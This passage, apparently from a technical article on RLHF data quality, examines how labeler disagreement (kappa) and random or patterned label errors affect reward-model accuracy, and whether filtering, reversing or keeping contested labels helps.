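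If two labelers made independent random errors at these rates, their kappa would be 0.16 at 30 percent and 0.04 at 40 percent. The unfiltered kappas for graded preferences discussed earlier ranged from 0.27 to 0.49. If random errors explain that disagreement, the error rates are well within the range where Gao and colleagues found that errors did fairly little harm.

The three kinds of error tested did similar harm at the same error rate: purely random flips, flips concentrated on close pairs, and flips caused by random mistakes in the score of each response. But they would not produce the same kappa. With errors in 20 percent of labels, kappa is 0.36 if every pair is equally affected, and 0.52 if half the pairs have no errors and the other half have 40 percent. None of the three is a habit that labelers share, so the finding of similar harm doesn't extend to a shared preference for longer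 responses.

Reward models trained on real preference data also tolerate random errors fairly well. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) found this on four datasets, although the models became less confident as errors increased. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), making a quarter of the labels random lowered accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, from 84.3 to 80.4 percent. The paper also found almost no loss from "systematic" noise, but it used that term for labelers using the rating scale differently, which is much less harmful than preferring the wrong response.

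In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained two sizes of reward model on about 160,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic, after randomly swapping the chosen and rejected responses in some of them. With a tenth of the pairs swapped, the smaller model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. But the average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected responses shrank much faster. The smaller model's gap halved when about 16 percent of the pairs were swapped, and the larger model's halved at about 33 percent.

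A correct reward model should produce a somewhat smaller gap when some labels are swapped, although Wu interprets the shrinkage as damage that accuracy doesn't reveal. If 80 percent of people choose one response, the fitted gap is 1.39. Swapping a tenth of the labels reduces the share to 74 percent and the gap to 1.05, but the same response still scores higher. If all the gaps shrank in proportion, a developer who picked the highest-scoring response would still get the same one.

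That kind of test is therefore more informative. Wu had a language model write 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, then used each reward model's scores to select among them. When a reward model trained on the original labels scored the selected responses, the benefit of selection shrank as more labels were swapped and disappeared at 50 percent, where the labels contained no information. Yet the scores each reward model gave its own selections rose with the number of responses available, even for the model trained on those uninformative labels.

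### When the errors follow a pattern

Wu also swapped 30 percent of the pairs, choosing them by score gap instead of at random. Swapping the pairs with the largest gaps left most of what the model had learned intact, while swapping those with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed it. The number of wrong labels was the same, but the smaller reward model changed its choice on 23 percent of test pairs in the first case and 40 percent in the second. If all labelers made these same errors, kappa would not change.

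*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) simulates labeling errors that depend on the content of the pair. It reports that two standard methods of training directly on preferences, including direct preference optimization, get worse quickly as these errors increase. A method that estimates the probability of an error on each pair did better, but the simulated errors followed a pattern it could learn. If a developer's labelers all share a habit, the developer may have no way to detect the pattern in their errors.

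Even a slight shift shared among labelers can matter. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give an example in which a fifth of the labels come from people whose condition makes them 15 points more likely to choose a certain kind of response. That kind of response is then chosen in 53 percent of the labels instead of 50, and a reward model that fits the labels exactly raises its score by 0.12 relative to the alternative. Kappa on these pairs rises from zero to 0.004, a change no overlap set could detect.

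Training the language model on these scores can magnify the shift. In theory, the odds of the favored response are multiplied by

e^(change in score gap / strength of the penalty for leaving the starting model)

With a penalty of 0.05, the value Stiennon and colleagues used for their main models, the odds would grow by a factor of about 11. Real training doesn't reach this optimum, and nobody has shown that labelers' preferences shift in this way. But the calculation shows why a bias too small to notice in the labels may be noticeable in the finished model.

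### The accuracy ceiling

Developers usually test a reward model on held-out labels, which come from the same labelers but aren't used in training. Disagreement among the labelers limits how accurate any model can be on this test. If 80 in 100 people would choose the first response, the best a model can do is always predict that choice, and it will be wrong for one label in five.

When every pair is equally clear and the order is randomized, the highest possible accuracy is

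(1 + √kappa) / 2

If some pairs are clearer than others, the ceiling is lower, but it can't be lower than raw agreement. It equals raw agreement only if people are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on all the rest.

| Raw agreement between labelers | Kappa | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.20 | 60–72% |
| 67% | 0.34 | 67–79% |
| 73% | 0.46 | 73–84% |
| 80% | 0.60 | 80–89% |

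Stiennon and colleagues' reward model matched labelers' choices between summaries of news articles 66.5 percent of the time, which they note is close to the 66.9 percent rate at which labelers agreed with one another. But a reward model can match labelers more often than another person does, because it can always predict the majority's choice, while individuals sometimes depart from it. Depending on how clarity varied between the pairs, this model's accuracy was anywhere from almost the highest possible to about 12 points below it.

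Accuracy on held-out labels can't be compared between datasets without knowing their agreement rates. Removing contested pairs from the test set also raises accuracy, even if the reward model is unchanged. To choose among their reward models, Stiennon and colleagues kept only the more confident labels in the test set, selected so that about 80 percent would match the researchers' own choices. This makes it easier to tell which model is better, but the resulting accuracies are for an easier test.

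*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) flags 39 percent of the labels in HH-RLHF as noise, but many of these may be honest choices on close pairs. According to Wu, the researchers who collected the dataset agreed with its labelers 63 percent of the time, so a careful person would disagree with about as many labels as the paper flags.

### Whether filtering helps

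Filtering raises kappa by design, but its effect on the reward model has to be measured separately. Stiennon and colleagues report that their attempts to filter the training data "generally hurt reward model accuracy." They asked labelers to rate their confidence in each choice and found that less confident labels were less useful for training the reward model, but keeping them was still better than dropping them. Leaving out workers with poorer agreement rates "did not help" either.

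They give no figures for these experiments, which measured how accurately the reward model predicted labelers' choices. The labelers had also passed a screening test, so even those with poorer agreement were probably fairly good. The result makes sense if their extra errors were mostly random, because a labeler who is right 65 percent of the time still adds information. It doesn't show that removing people with a systematic bias would be useless. If most labelers shared the bias, keeping it would even raise the measured accuracy.

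Filtering also has to improve the labels enough to offset the loss of data. Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the training data raised accuracy by about 1.1 points, so discarding half of it would lower accuracy by about that much unless the remaining labels were better. Effects this small are hard to measure. In Wu's experiment, swapping a tenth of the pairs changed the reward model's choice on 11 percent of the test pairs. If filtering changed as many choices, a developer would need about 9,000 test pairs to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a one-point difference in accuracy.

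Gao and colleagues found that removing more than half of the data, by dropping close pairs, improved the language model when errors were concentrated on those pairs or came from mistaken scores. It did not help when labels were flipped purely at random, because such flips are as common on clear pairs as on close ones. Very strict filtering made the model worse because too little data remained. They selected the pairs using the same reward model that defined the correct answers, which developers cannot do with human preferences.

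Dropping too many close pairs can cause another problem. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) found that a reward model trained only on the pairs with the strongest preferences quickly fitted them almost perfectly but learned surface patterns. Labelers would probably have a very high kappa on such pairs, so the pairs with the highest agreement may make a poor training set.

Some developers reverse suspicious labels instead of removing them. In the same paper, the fifth of the data with the weakest estimated preferences hurt the reward model, and reversing those labels improved its performance on a validation set. *RLTHF* (2025) reversed the labels that conflicted with a model's judgments, which were 25 percent of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20 percent in the Reddit summarization data. Language models trained on the changed labels beat the starting model more often than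 those trained on the original labels did.

These results suggest that many of the disputed labels were wrong. But Wu's swaps of close pairs did great harm, so the benefit of reversing labels depends on how the developer selects them. It also depends on the judge used to measure the outcome. If the model used to identify disputed labels favors long responses and the final judge does too, reversing labels will look like an improvement whether or not users would agree.

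### Training on the disagreement

Developers can also keep contested pairs and train on every label instead of the majority's choice, but a standard reward model can't make full use of the extra information. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models both ways on MultiPref and HelpSteer2 and found that the gap between the two responses' scores was about as large on contested pairs as on pairs where labelers agreed. For example, a model trained on combined HelpSteer2 scores rated the responses an average of 1.57 points apart when labelers agreed on the winner and 1.34 points apart when labelers strongly preferred opposite responses.

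Zhang and colleagues then trained reward models that predict a range of scores for each response instead of a single number, so that a wide range can indicate disagreement. These models were better than standard reward models at telling contested pairs from agreed ones, by 0.16 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A developer could use such a model to decide when a chatbot should ask what the user wants, but the test measured only how well the reward models recognized disagreement. Ali and colleagues' toxicity results, which favored keeping every rating, are closer to evidence about the finished model.

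### Which changes should worry a developer

A moderate fall in kappa caused by random carelessness mainly wastes money. By the earlier formula, a fall from 0.46 to 0.36 is like losing a third of the labels, which at Stiennon and colleagues' rate would reduce accuracy by less than a percentage point. A fall from 0.14 to 0.04 is like losing three-quarters of them, so a developer whose labelers already have a low kappa should react to smaller changes.

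A fall in agreement is more serious if the disagreements have a pattern. Reidsma and Carletta suggest testing whether two coders' labels are related on the items they disagree about, but this doesn't work with only two options because those labels are always opposite. A developer can instead count how often one labeler chose the longer response when the two disagreed. In the earlier example, the labelers disagreed on 54 of the 200 pairs. If one of them chose the longer response in 35 or more of those 54, chance would be an unlikely explanation.

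An unexplained rise in kappa deserves the same attention, since it may mean that a shortcut has spread or that labelers with minority tastes have left. Kappa may not move at all in response to other harmful changes, such as a shortcut that is just starting to spread or a small shift in everyone's preferences. Held-out labels from the same workforce will contain the same bias, so to detect these changes the developer needs a test set labeled by people outside the workforce, with enough pairs in which the longer or more polished response is worse.
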